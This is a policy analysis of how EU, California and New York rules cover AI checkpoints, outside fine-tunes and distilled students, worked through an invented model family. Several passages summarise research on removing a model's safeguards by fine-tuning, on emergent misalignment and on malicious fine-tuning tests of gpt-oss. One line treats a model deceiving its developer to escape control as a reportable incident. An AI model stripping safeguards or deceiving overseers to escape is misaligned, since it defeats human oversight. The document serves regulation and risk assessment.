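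Whether that would be right depends on how the developer measures capability. Under the Code, testers doing full risk assessments should put in as much effort as a realistic attacker would, using methods that include fine-tuning. The exemption does not specify how to compare models. If developers compared raw scores, they could fail to protect the checkpoints that gain most from further training. An open model with the same score might improve much less because its pre-training was smaller.

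Outside testers may not see the strongest checkpoint. Signatories commit to giving independent evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version on the market and to its counterpart with the fewest safeguards. This commitment does not cover a stronger checkpoint that the developer has kept to itself, even though AISI found large differences between two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview.

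The duties end at different times. The developer must monitor a released model until it withdraws the model from the market, and must keep the documentation for at least ten years after the model first went on sale. It must protect unpublished weights against theft for as long as they exist. A developer that wants to end its duties for C1 therefore has a reason to delete it, but deletion would destroy evidence that could later show when P acquired its dangerous ability.

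### When a change calls for a new assessment

Signatories of the Code write a Model Report for the AI Office before they put a model on the market. The report describes each version that is on the market, about to go on the market or in use, and how the versions differ in safeguards and risks. Use by anyone counts, so C2 belongs in P's report once the partner is working with it. C1 belongs there only if someone at the developer is using it. The report must also explain how the model has helped to develop other models, so P's report would have to cover the text that P wrote for S.

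A signatory must update the report when it has reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools, more computing power at the time of use, and serious incidents involving the model or a similar one. Better test methods can also be a reason, even if the model has not changed. The discovery in month 10 would clearly qualify. A developer that has deliberately changed the model must finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. In other cases it has a "reasonable" time, which the Code does not specify in days. Developers must also update the report on each of their most capable models every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

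Under the Code, a developer can skip outside evaluation and the six-monthly updates for a smaller sibling model, such as the cheap one it sells beside its flagship, if the sibling counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a *safe reference model*. The reference model must be an accepted model that the developer knows well and whose risks it has no good reason to think unacceptable. The sibling must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no more than trivially higher on relevant quick benchmarks, and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk.

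The comparison is made separately for each risk, so a sibling could qualify on cyberattack risk but fail on biological weapons risk. This is sensible because DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1 each outperformed the other on some tests. Safeguards also count, so if the developer judged the flagship acceptable only because of strict filters, a sibling with the same knowledge and weaker filters would probably fail the last condition. A sibling can rely on the comparison only while the flagship keeps its status as a safe reference.

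### The grace period for older models

The AI Act gives providers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's guidelines apply this to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle", so the 2027 deadline also covers later versions.

Suppose a company released a model in June 2025, then in 2026 releases a much stronger version made by applying far more reinforcement learning to the same pre-trained base. On the Commission's reading, this is still the old model, and the company has until August 2027 to comply. A rival that released its first model in September 2025 has had to comply from the start, even if its model is weaker. The rule therefore gives companies an incentive to build on old bases, at least until the deadline.

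The Act treats older high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, differently from older general-purpose models. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system that was on the market before the rules for it apply comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so an unchanged system can stay outside the Act indefinitely. Older general-purpose models get extra time to comply, which ends on the same day for all of them, and an overhaul by the provider does not end it sooner.

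The Code also allows a model that was on the market before its safety chapter came out to serve as a safe reference model without having gone through the full risk assessment, provided that the developer knows the model well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The stronger 2026 version should not inherit this advantage from the 2025 release, because the Code compares individual versions.

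### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, in an amended form that copies much of the Californian text. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, by the law firm Cooley, compares the two laws. Both regulate "frontier models", which are broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

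Post-training can therefore take a model over the limit, as it can in the EU. A model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training becomes a frontier model if its developer adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. But the American laws only add later work to a model's total, and have no equivalent of the European rule that all stages of development are one model. On a literal reading, the checkpoint saved before that reinforcement learning is not a frontier model, although every later stage of the same training may be. In the invented family, C1 and C2 qualify by their own compute, but C0 does not. An in-house student such as S is outside both laws if its own total stays below 10^26. New York's original text would have included students distilled from a frontier model, but the amendments removed that provision.

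New York requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley finds the same rule in California. The basic report is short and covers matters such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

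Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, other than for developing or evaluating the model itself. If the partner in the invented family received C2 for its own business in month 8, the developer owed a report on C2 then, two months before it recognised that P had crossed the threshold. The report would have described what the developer knew at the time.

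Neither law sets a figure for a "substantial" modification. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* shows that both require large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. Each company therefore writes its own test. A California State Assembly committee's analysis described this as the general method of SB 53, which requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks but does not prescribe standards. The test is still enforceable in part, since California's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also make further rules, which could narrow developers' choice of test.

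A compute test in a company's framework would miss some important changes, because removing a model's refusals takes very little training. It might also catch changes that add no danger, such as a large amount of further training on customer-service conversations. A test based on new capabilities and changes to safeguards would fit the purpose of the reports better, but outsiders would find it harder to check.

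The definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer storing a frontier model, as well as from developing, using or deploying it, so it can apply to unreleased versions. Large developers must also explain in their frameworks how they secure unreleased weights and manage risks from using models in-house. A stored C1 is therefore within the subject matter of both laws, even though the developer does not have to publish a transparency report on it.

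| Event | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer releases a changed version | Update the assessment before release if the change undermines the case for accepting the risk | Publish a report by the time of release if the change is substantial | Same as California |
| Developer uses an unreleased version in-house | Describe the version in the Model Report | Large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months | Same as California |
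| Someone steals the weights | Report within five days of learning that the model was involved | Report within 15 days of discovery if death or injury results | Report within 72 hours if death or injury results |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These rules differ most when a dormant checkpoint is stolen. A signatory of the European Code that lost C1 to hackers would have five days to report it. California and New York share a definition of a critical safety incident, and under it unauthorised access to weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. By then the thief might have had months to train C1 further. Some thefts could qualify in other ways, for instance if the model deceived its developer to escape control.

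### One set of weights sold under two names

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, as do the 5.1 versions that followed, so each pair is one model on the Commission's reading. Under the Code, a single risk assessment must consider the less restricted Mythos version and any helpful-only version, however few people can use them, and the Model Report must describe how the safeguards differ.

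The state laws leave more to the company. Both versions in a pair have the same training compute, so either both are frontier models or neither is. Whether Mythos needs separate disclosure depends on whether Anthropic's framework treats looser safeguards as a substantial modification. This matters little if both versions are released together, because a developer can put the required information in a larger document such as a system card. Anthropic published one card for the 5.1 pair.

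Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, they also have the same underlying abilities, so Anthropic's finding that Mythos had reached CB-1 applied equally to Fable's weights. Fable's additional classifiers justify offering it to the general public, but a thief who copied the weights could run them without the classifiers. Rules can therefore reasonably set different access conditions for the two models, but not different security requirements for their weights.

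### Shelving the model that crossed

If a developer finds before release that a model has crossed a danger threshold, it may withhold that model and train a replacement from an earlier checkpoint. Suppose P's developer shelves P in month 10, returns to C1 and trains P2 from it with different reinforcement learning.

In the EU, P2 is the same model as P because both come from one pre-training run. Only a new large pre-training run would begin a new lifecycle, so the developer's records on P remain part of the file. If P is still the most advanced version, the Code requires the developer to consider it in the risk assessment for P2, even though no customer will ever use P.

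This assumes the model is on the EU market. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The European Commission counts in-house use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights in the EU. If the partner that received C2 in month 8 is in the EU and received it under a commercial arrangement, the model was already on the market, and shelving P did not remove it.

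In California and New York, P2 would need its own transparency report at release, because it began with 3 × 10^26 FLOP of pre-training. P would need none, since the developer never deployed it. If the developer had used P in-house, it would send the state authorities a summary of any assessment of the resulting risks. The public report on P2 would have to summarise the assessment of P2, but its listed contents do not include results for an abandoned sibling trained from the same checkpoint. Customers could therefore receive P2 without learning that the same base, after different training, had crossed a danger threshold.

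## Fine-tunes and other modified copies made by someone else

The partner that received C2's weights in month 8 could change them without the developer's help. It fine-tuned C2 to make F, but could also have compressed the weights, merged them with another model's or given the model new tools. If the developer had done any of this itself, the European Commission would treat the result as a further stage of P. An outsider's changes come under a different test, which normally makes the outsider responsible for the resulting model only if the changes are very large. California and New York probably impose no duties on an outsider who fine-tunes a frontier model, unless it uses an enormous amount of its own compute. In both states, protection against smaller changes depends mainly on what the original developer does before it hands over the weights.

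### The EU's one-third rule

The recitals of the AI Act, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, recognise that someone may modify or fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one. But Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who must then comply with its rules. One recital limits a provider's duties after fine-tuning to the change itself, without making clear whether this covers an outsider who did the fine-tuning. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that it does. Otherwise, a company could fine-tune a systemic-risk model on hate speech from the online forum 4chan, and nobody would have to run the Act's safety evaluations on the resulting chatbot, because the original provider did not make the change and might not know about it.

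The European Commission agrees that an outsider can become a provider, but only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This position draws on general guidance about EU product law, under which a product may count as new after an overhaul meant to change its original performance, purpose or type. As a rough guide, a change is significant if it took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

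C2 took 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the line for F is about 1.2 × 10^26. If the Commission instead measured against P, as the finished form of the same model, the line would be about 1.3 × 10^26. F's 5 × 10^24 FLOP is less than a twentieth of either figure, so the partner does not become F's provider. If the partner sells a product that uses F, it may still have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, which are products built around models.

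The test applies only to someone independent of the original provider. If the partner had made F on the developer's behalf, F would be another stage of P. Fine-tuning through an API (a connection that lets customers use a model on the company's own servers) is harder to classify, because the customer supplies the data but the company does the training and keeps the weights. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model, which suggests the company could be the modifier. The partner is clearly a downstream modifier, because it holds C2's weights and trained F itself.

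How strictly the Commission will apply the one-third line is uncertain. Its guidelines ask whether a modification is significant, treat compute as only an indication of that, and always require a case-by-case assessment. The Commission's FAQ is firmer, saying that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, gives the example of a modifier that crosses the line and also materially changes the model's generality or risk. If the partner had trained F to attack computer networks and tests showed a large jump in ability, the guidelines would leave room to treat the partner as a provider, but the FAQ would not.

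### When the modifier doesn't know the original compute

Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the European Commission sets a substitute threshold for modifiers who cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff for that class. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the amount above which the Commission generally considers a model that can generate language to be general-purpose.

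| Original model | Its training compute (FLOP) | Line if the modifier knows this | Line if the modifier cannot know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small general-purpose model | 3 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Model just under the systemic-risk limit | 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Model just over the limit | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| C2 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

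F is above the substitute line, so if the partner cannot know or estimate C2's compute, the partner becomes the provider of F, and the Commission presumes that F is a systemic-risk model because C2 was one. The partner can therefore have some of the Act's heaviest duties for F, or none of its duties for model providers, depending on whether it can know or estimate that compute.

The partner can probably avoid this result, because a rough estimate of C2's training compute would be enough. F stays under a third of C2's compute as long as C2 took more than 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and C2 took 23 times that. The partner can count C2's parameters from the weights. If there were a trillion, C2 would reach 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP after only 2.5 trillion training tokens, using the Commission's formula of six operations per parameter per token. The developer could also tell the partner C2's actual compute, and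 a careful partner would ask for it in the contract.

For models that crossed the compute limit, the substitute line is never higher than the true one, so a modifier gains nothing by not knowing the original model's training compute. But the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk. If it designated a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the true line would be 2 × 10^24 FLOP, but a modifier who did not know the model's training compute could use up to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

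### What the modifier takes on, and why the line is so high

A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has fairly light duties. It must update the existing technical documentation to describe its changes, and its copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the data it used. Modifiers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modifier must also notify the Commission and report the compute it used and how it estimated that figure. It must then meet the other systemic-risk duties for the modified model, including risk assessment. CMS describes a modifier's duties as limited to its modification, but the European Commission's guidelines state that limit only for documentation, copyright and training data. A risk assessment limited to the change would make little sense, since F's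 danger would come from the combination of C2's knowledge and the partner's training. The partner would have to assess F as a whole while knowing little about how the developer trained C2. Like an original provider, it could argue in its notification that F does not match the most advanced models.

The Commission expects a change above the line to matter to regulators and to businesses that build on the model. It also expects such a change to involve a lot of new data, which makes the copyright duties relevant. For systemic-risk models, it adds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a change would affect the risk. The line is relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a larger model. With a fixed line, someone fine-tuning a large model could become a provider while someone fine-tuning a small one on the same data would not.

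If outsiders take responsibility for large modifications because the original provider could not foresee them, the provider ought to foresee smaller ones and include them in its own risk assessment. The guidelines do not say this outright, but the Code of Practice takes a similar approach by having testers fine-tune a model as a realistic attacker would.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its criterion. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking", because it expects modifiers to use more compute over time.

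### Changes that are hard to count

Quantising C2, giving it a new system prompt or connecting it to a library of documents uses no training compute, so these changes fall below the line however much they affect the model's behaviour.

Merging is harder to assess. When a company builds a model by combining existing weights, the European Commission expects it to count the compute used to produce all of them. If the same method applied to an outsider's modification, someone who averaged C2 with another model of the same training compute would have added 100 per cent of C2's compute, though the averaging would take almost none. If only the averaging counted, the merge would never come near the threshold. In its section on modifiers, the Commission does not specify which method to use. The first could make a hobbyist who merged two downloaded models a provider of a systemic-risk model, and the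 second would not account for any new combination of skills.

It is also unclear whether the compute used in successive fine-tunes must be added together. Suppose the partner trained C2 in three rounds, using 5 × 10^25 FLOP each time. Each round is about 14 per cent of C2's original compute, but together they are 43 per cent. If the rounds are counted separately, the partner could stay under the line indefinitely by dividing its work.

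A similar gap appears when two companies together take a model over the systemic-risk limit. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another fine-tunes it with 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP is over the limit, but the second company does not become a provider because it used less than a third of the original compute. According to Hacker and Holweg, the Commission's draft of April 2025 would have made the second company a provider. They supported that rule because it would have stopped companies from escaping the systemic-risk duties by splitting up development. The Commission left the rule out of the guidelines it published in July, though it can still designate a model because of its capabilities.

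### Derivatives in California's vetoed bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) dealt much more explicitly with changes made by outsiders. The governor vetoed it, but it shows another way to divide the work between a developer and the people who modify its models.

The bill applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. An outsider that fine-tuned one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it. The bill classed copies fine-tuned below that threshold as "derivatives" of the original model, along with unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The original developer's duties extended to all of these derivatives.

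Some of those duties, such as being able to shut derivatives down and protecting them against unauthorised access, applied only to derivatives that the developer controlled. But the developer had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives in general from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Its testing had to consider modifications made after training, and whether someone could use the model to create another dangerous one. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the bill, also includes a duty to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace harms caused by a derivative to that derivative.

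If the bill had applied to the invented family, P's developer would not have needed a way to shut down F on the partner's machines. But before giving the partner C2, the developer would have had to consider what a fine-tune like F might do. It could not have handed C2 over for commercial use if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause critical harm.

However, the bill's definition was flawed. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, F's fine-tuning would have cost about $5 million, so F would have been neither a covered model nor a derivative. The same would have been true of the cheap fine-tunes that remove a model's refusals. The legislators may have meant $10 million as the upper limit for derivatives, which would include all smaller fine-tunes, but the wording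 is ambiguous.

The bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 was 30 per cent of its general threshold, close to the Commission's fraction, but it did not rise with the original model's training compute. For someone fine-tuning C2, it would have been about a quarter of the EU threshold.

### Whose compute counts in California and New York

California's current law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act count compute from both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. F's total is 3.55 × 10^26, almost all inherited from C2. The partner's status therefore depends on whether it can become a frontier developer through compute that someone else used.

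If inherited compute counted, anyone who briefly fine-tuned an openly available model above the compute threshold would become a frontier developer. They would have to publish a transparency report before making the result available to others, although the heavier duties would still apply only to large companies. The more likely reading is that a frontier developer must have used that much compute itself. The partner would then need to use 20 times as much compute as it used on F to qualify.

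This reading spares small modifiers, but it has the same weakness as the EU rule when companies divide the work. If one company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another added 2 × 10^25, the result would exceed the 10^26 threshold although neither company had used that many operations itself. Each could argue that it was not a frontier developer.

### Small changes with large effects

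The compute used to modify a model can be a poor guide to how much the model changed. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a review by Davidson and colleagues of techniques for improving models after training. For most of the techniques, achieving the same benchmark gain through extra training compute would have required more than a fivefold increase, and for many, more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

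For C2, 1 per cent would be 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 33 times less than the EU line. The comparison is limited because the gains were on particular benchmarks, and a fivefold gain on one task does not make a model equivalent to one with five times the training. The techniques also included better prompts and scaffolding (programs that organise a model's work on a task), which need no fine-tuning. But the finding undermines the assumption that a modification using little compute changes a model little.

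Removing safeguards takes even less compute. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through its API to act on harmful instructions, despite checks on the training data and on the model's inputs and outputs. In other work, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets unintentionally weakened models' safety training. Hacker and Holweg describe emergent misalignment, in which a small amount of fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour widely and unexpectedly. A modifier could therefore make a model more dangerous without knowing it, and neither the modifier nor a regulator could tell from the amount of compute used.

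There is less evidence that such changes have caused harm in practice. Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm. They consider it plausible that people used modified image generators to make some of the fake pornography and disinformation in the news, but could not confirm it.

The main argument for a high line is that it spares many modifiers from regulation. When Williams and colleagues wrote, Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted over 900,000, many apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Most could not afford the testing expected of a frontier developer. Regulation tends to burden small firms most, and if each had to assess its fine-tune for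 bioweapon risks, some would leave the market and others would ignore the law. Regulators could not check them all. A modifier may also know too little about the original model to find a risk, or have too little access to fix it.

These arguments support an exemption for most modifiers, but they don't show that compute is the best way to choose who gets one. A company that fine-tunes a frontier model on industrial maintenance records and one that trains it on virology experiments may use the same amount of compute.

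### Judging the change by its likely effects

Hacker and Holweg consider two ways to add a judgement about danger to the compute count. The first would treat every fine-tune as substantial unless tests show otherwise, but they conclude that this would burden modifiers who lack the staff to run the tests. They instead suggest keeping the one-third compute threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a short structured assessment of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan revealed major risks. Connecting a model to a company's ordinary archive or fine-tuning it on carefully selected industrial data would usually pass the scan. Fine-tuning it on hate speech would fail, and connecting it to a nuclear oversight agency's files probably would too.

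Under this test, the partner's status would depend on what it trained F to do, which is a better guide to danger than the size of the training run. But the partner would carry out the scan itself, and it would avoid a provider's duties if it found no major risk. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that firms have strong incentives to avoid becoming providers. They partly address this by proposing that the original provider and the modifier each test their own version. If the provider keeps a copy of the original model, the two parties can run the same request on both versions to see whether a harmful answer came from the original or the change.

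Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance for everyone and a legal duty on original developers to consider how others might modify their models. They would regulate modifiers directly only if harms continued. Even then, the rules would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier had knowingly made significant changes to its safeguards or had some other reason to think the modification could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. For compute, they suggest starting with a very high threshold, such as 10 per cent of the one that brings the original developer under regulation.

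With the EU threshold, this would be 10^24 FLOP. F used five times that, so the partner would have to register and show either that F posed no unacceptable risk or that it had taken effective precautions. Even a much smaller fine-tune could come under the rule after month 10, if P's developer warned the partner that C2 might be able to reach the same dangerous capability. A modifier's duties could therefore change as more was learned about the original model, which a pure compute test does not allow. But someone who deliberately removed a model's safeguards would be unlikely to register, so the rule would mainly help with careless modifiers and give regulators grounds to act against any malicious ones they found.

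Duties on the original developer can also fail. A developer that offers fine-tuning through an API can limit how much training it allows, screen customers and data, and withdraw access. Williams and colleagues warn that such duties could lead developers to ban useful modifications or monitor customers too closely, and that many of these controls would be impractical once the weights are public. C2 falls between API access and public weights, because the developer could choose the partner and set contract conditions but could not observe the training.

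### Testing fine-tunes before release

A developer can't control how others modify a model after releasing its weights, but it can test the worst modifications before release. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before releasing gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a thorough risk assessment of such a release should include the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model.

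In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats, gave the model a web browser, and trained it on the tasks with reinforcement learning. For cybersecurity, they trained it in a programming environment to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

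The modified versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" capability threshold in both fields. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests of gpt-oss-120b and concluded that it had not reached "High" even after this training. The researchers also found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models but did not substantially advance them. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well. OpenAI decided to release the models partly because of these results, and it kept the malicious versions private.

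OpenAI used its own training methods, which few attackers could match, so its tests probably pushed the model further than most real misuse would. But a developer tests for a limited time with the techniques it knows, while an attacker with downloaded weights can wait for better ones. OpenAI also judged its own model and focused on two kinds of danger. The result is good evidence of what an outsider could do with gpt-oss in 2025, but weaker evidence of what one could do with the same weights several years later.

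Tests of this kind could also spare thousands of modifiers from running their own. Williams and colleagues suggest exempting people who alter a model's safeguards if its developer has shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk without them. Developers could support such an exemption by showing that the model stays below that level of risk even after malicious fine-tuning.

P's developer could have applied the same method to C2 before month 8. If further training on dangerous subjects had brought C2 close to P's level in those subjects, the developer would have had evidence of the danger before the partner received the weights, and at least two months before it recognised that P had crossed the threshold.

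## Smaller models distilled from the threshold-crossing model

The partner's fine-tune F inherited C2's weights and the compute that went into them. The student S has none of P's weights and learned only from text that P wrote, so most compute thresholds treat it almost as if it had been trained from scratch. In the EU, whoever makes S must count the compute P used to write that text but can leave out the far larger amount used to train P. The current laws of California and New York do not mention distillation. New York's legislature passed a rule aimed at student models but removed it in March 2026.

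### What a student's maker must count in the EU

An annex to the European Commission's guidelines sets these counting rules, and S shows how they work in practice.

S has 50 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose P has a trillion parameters and wrote one trillion of those tokens. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^12 FLOP, so P used 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total for S is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the limit of 10^25, so the Commission does not presume that S is a systemic-risk model.

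Whether S exceeds the limit depends heavily on how the developer made the training text. Developers often ask the teacher for many answers and keep the best, and the Commission wants them to count the discarded ones too. After its own training, S is 7 × 10^24 FLOP below the limit, which is enough for P to write 3.5 trillion tokens. S needs one trillion, so it would exceed the limit if the developer kept less than about 29 per cent of what P wrote. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and keeps 10. At that rate, P would write 10 trillion tokens, and the total for S would be 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

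A developer can also train a student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which requires running the teacher over all the student's training text. The annex does not discuss this method, but its general rule is that providers count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If P processed all 10 trillion tokens, S would again reach 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

| How the developer makes the student | Student's own training (FLOP) | Teacher's work that counts (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
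|---|---|---|---|
| P writes 1 trillion tokens and S trains on all of them | 3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 |
| P writes 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps 1 trillion | 3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| The same, but the developer publishes everything P wrote | 3 × 10^24 | 0 | 3 × 10^24 |
| S learns P's probabilities for all 10 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
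| S writes 1 trillion tokens for T, a second student of the same size | 3 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^24 |

The third row follows from an exemption for publicly accessible synthetic data, meaning data generated by a model. The Commission exempts this data because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other text on the internet. But the exemption also helps a developer that knows where the text came from. That developer could publish P's output and subtract 2 × 10^25 FLOP from the total for S, though everyone else could then train on the same output.

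The Commission does not explain why it leaves out the teacher's training. If providers had to include it, every student of P would start at 4 × 10^26 FLOP, even one small enough to run on a phone, and the total would be almost useless for judging what the student could do. Leaving it out works well if a student's abilities match its own training compute, but it can understate what a distilled model can do. DeepSeek found that distillation gave small models better results than training them directly with reinforcement learning.

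Lawyers have read the annex differently. DLA Piper's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) advises that developers of distilled and quantised versions must count the compute behind the original model. This is correct for a quantised copy, because the annex requires providers to include the compute behind any existing weights they build into a model, but it contradicts the annex for a student with new weights. DLA Piper was discussing the 10^23 FLOP mark for general-purpose models, but the same approach would put S at 40 times the systemic-risk limit.

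Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), but these are probably mistakes rather than signs of a newer version. The guidelines' official page is dated 18 July 2025, and the thresholds Mayer Brown describes are the 2025 ones.

### Students too small to count as general-purpose

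The annex defines training compute in two ways. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, providers use the cumulative total, which includes the compute the teacher used to write training text. For other purposes, they count only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. Writing training text does not update the student's parameters, so the teacher's compute seems to be excluded from this narrower count.

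A very small student can fall below 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission's usual threshold for a general-purpose model. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens uses 9 × 10^22 FLOP. If P generated every token, using another 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the cumulative total would exceed the systemic-risk limit, but that limit applies only to general-purpose models, and the student would still not be one under the usual test. The Commission allows exceptions for models below the threshold that are unusually general and can do a wide range of tasks competently. A good student might qualify, but its developer would have to recognise this without relying on the compute figure.

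### A capable student below the limit

A student trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still be a systemic-risk model, because exceeding that limit only creates a presumption of high capability. On the European Commission's reading, the duties begin as soon as the student's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. But the duty to notify the Commission depends on the compute figure, or on a large modification of a model already in the class. The developer of such a student could therefore owe all the safety duties without having to notify the Commission.

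The Commission can also designate such a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. The developer must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

Both routes compare the student with the best models of the day, and the Commission expects that standard to rise. Suppose S goes on sale a year after P with the same ability to help with a biological weapon, and other developers' models have moved well ahead by then. S may no longer be among the most advanced models, even though it could help an attacker as much as P could. The Commission could still designate S on the ground that its impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models, which is plausible for a cheap model with many users. But a test for dangerous capability, such as Anthropic's CB-1, would fit this case better because its threshold does not rise as other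 models improve.

### Students that start from another company's model

S began with random weights, but many student models, like DeepSeek's, start from an existing open model. The EU's rules for downstream modifiers then apply, though they are poorly suited to distillation.

For example, a developer might train an open model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Another company might then fine-tune it on one trillion tokens written by P, using 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a tenth of the original compute, well below the one-third mark at which the European Commission generally regards a modifier as a provider. If the 2 × 10^24 FLOP that P used to write the text also counted, the total would reach 43 per cent and the company would become a provider.

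The narrower definition of training compute probably applies here, because the open model is below the systemic-risk limit. If so, the company is not the provider of its student, although the student may have gained much more from P's answers than the fine-tuning compute indicates. The open model's developer is responsible for its own model and may not know that the student exists, and P's developer did not make the student. No company would then owe a provider's duties for the student, which combines the open model's knowledge with P's demonstrations.

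The one-third mark is only a guide. DLA Piper reports seeing small fine-tuning datasets quickly change the capabilities of open models with far less than a third of the original compute, and thinks the Commission could find a significant change in such cases. Distillation from a much stronger teacher would be a good candidate for such a finding, if the Commission knew about it.

### When teacher and student have the same developer

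If P's developer also made S, the European Commission's guidelines are ambiguous about whether S is a separate model. The lifecycle rule might make S a stage of P, but the annex gives a student model its own compute total. That total would have no purpose if S were a later stage of P, because P is already 40 times over the limit.

An earlier draft of the guidelines, the European Commission's *Targeted Consultation in Preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (April 2025), was clearer. It treated any model that the same company made through another large pre-training run as a "distinct model". Each distinct model would have needed its own documentation, training-data summary and assessment of systemic risks. The final guidelines dropped the sentence about pre-training runs and a rule that would have treated a provider's own large modifications as distinct models.

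Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) concludes that a new large pre-training run still creates a new model under the final text. This seems the better reading. On this reading S is a separate model, because it started from random weights and nine-tenths of its training text came from people or other sources.

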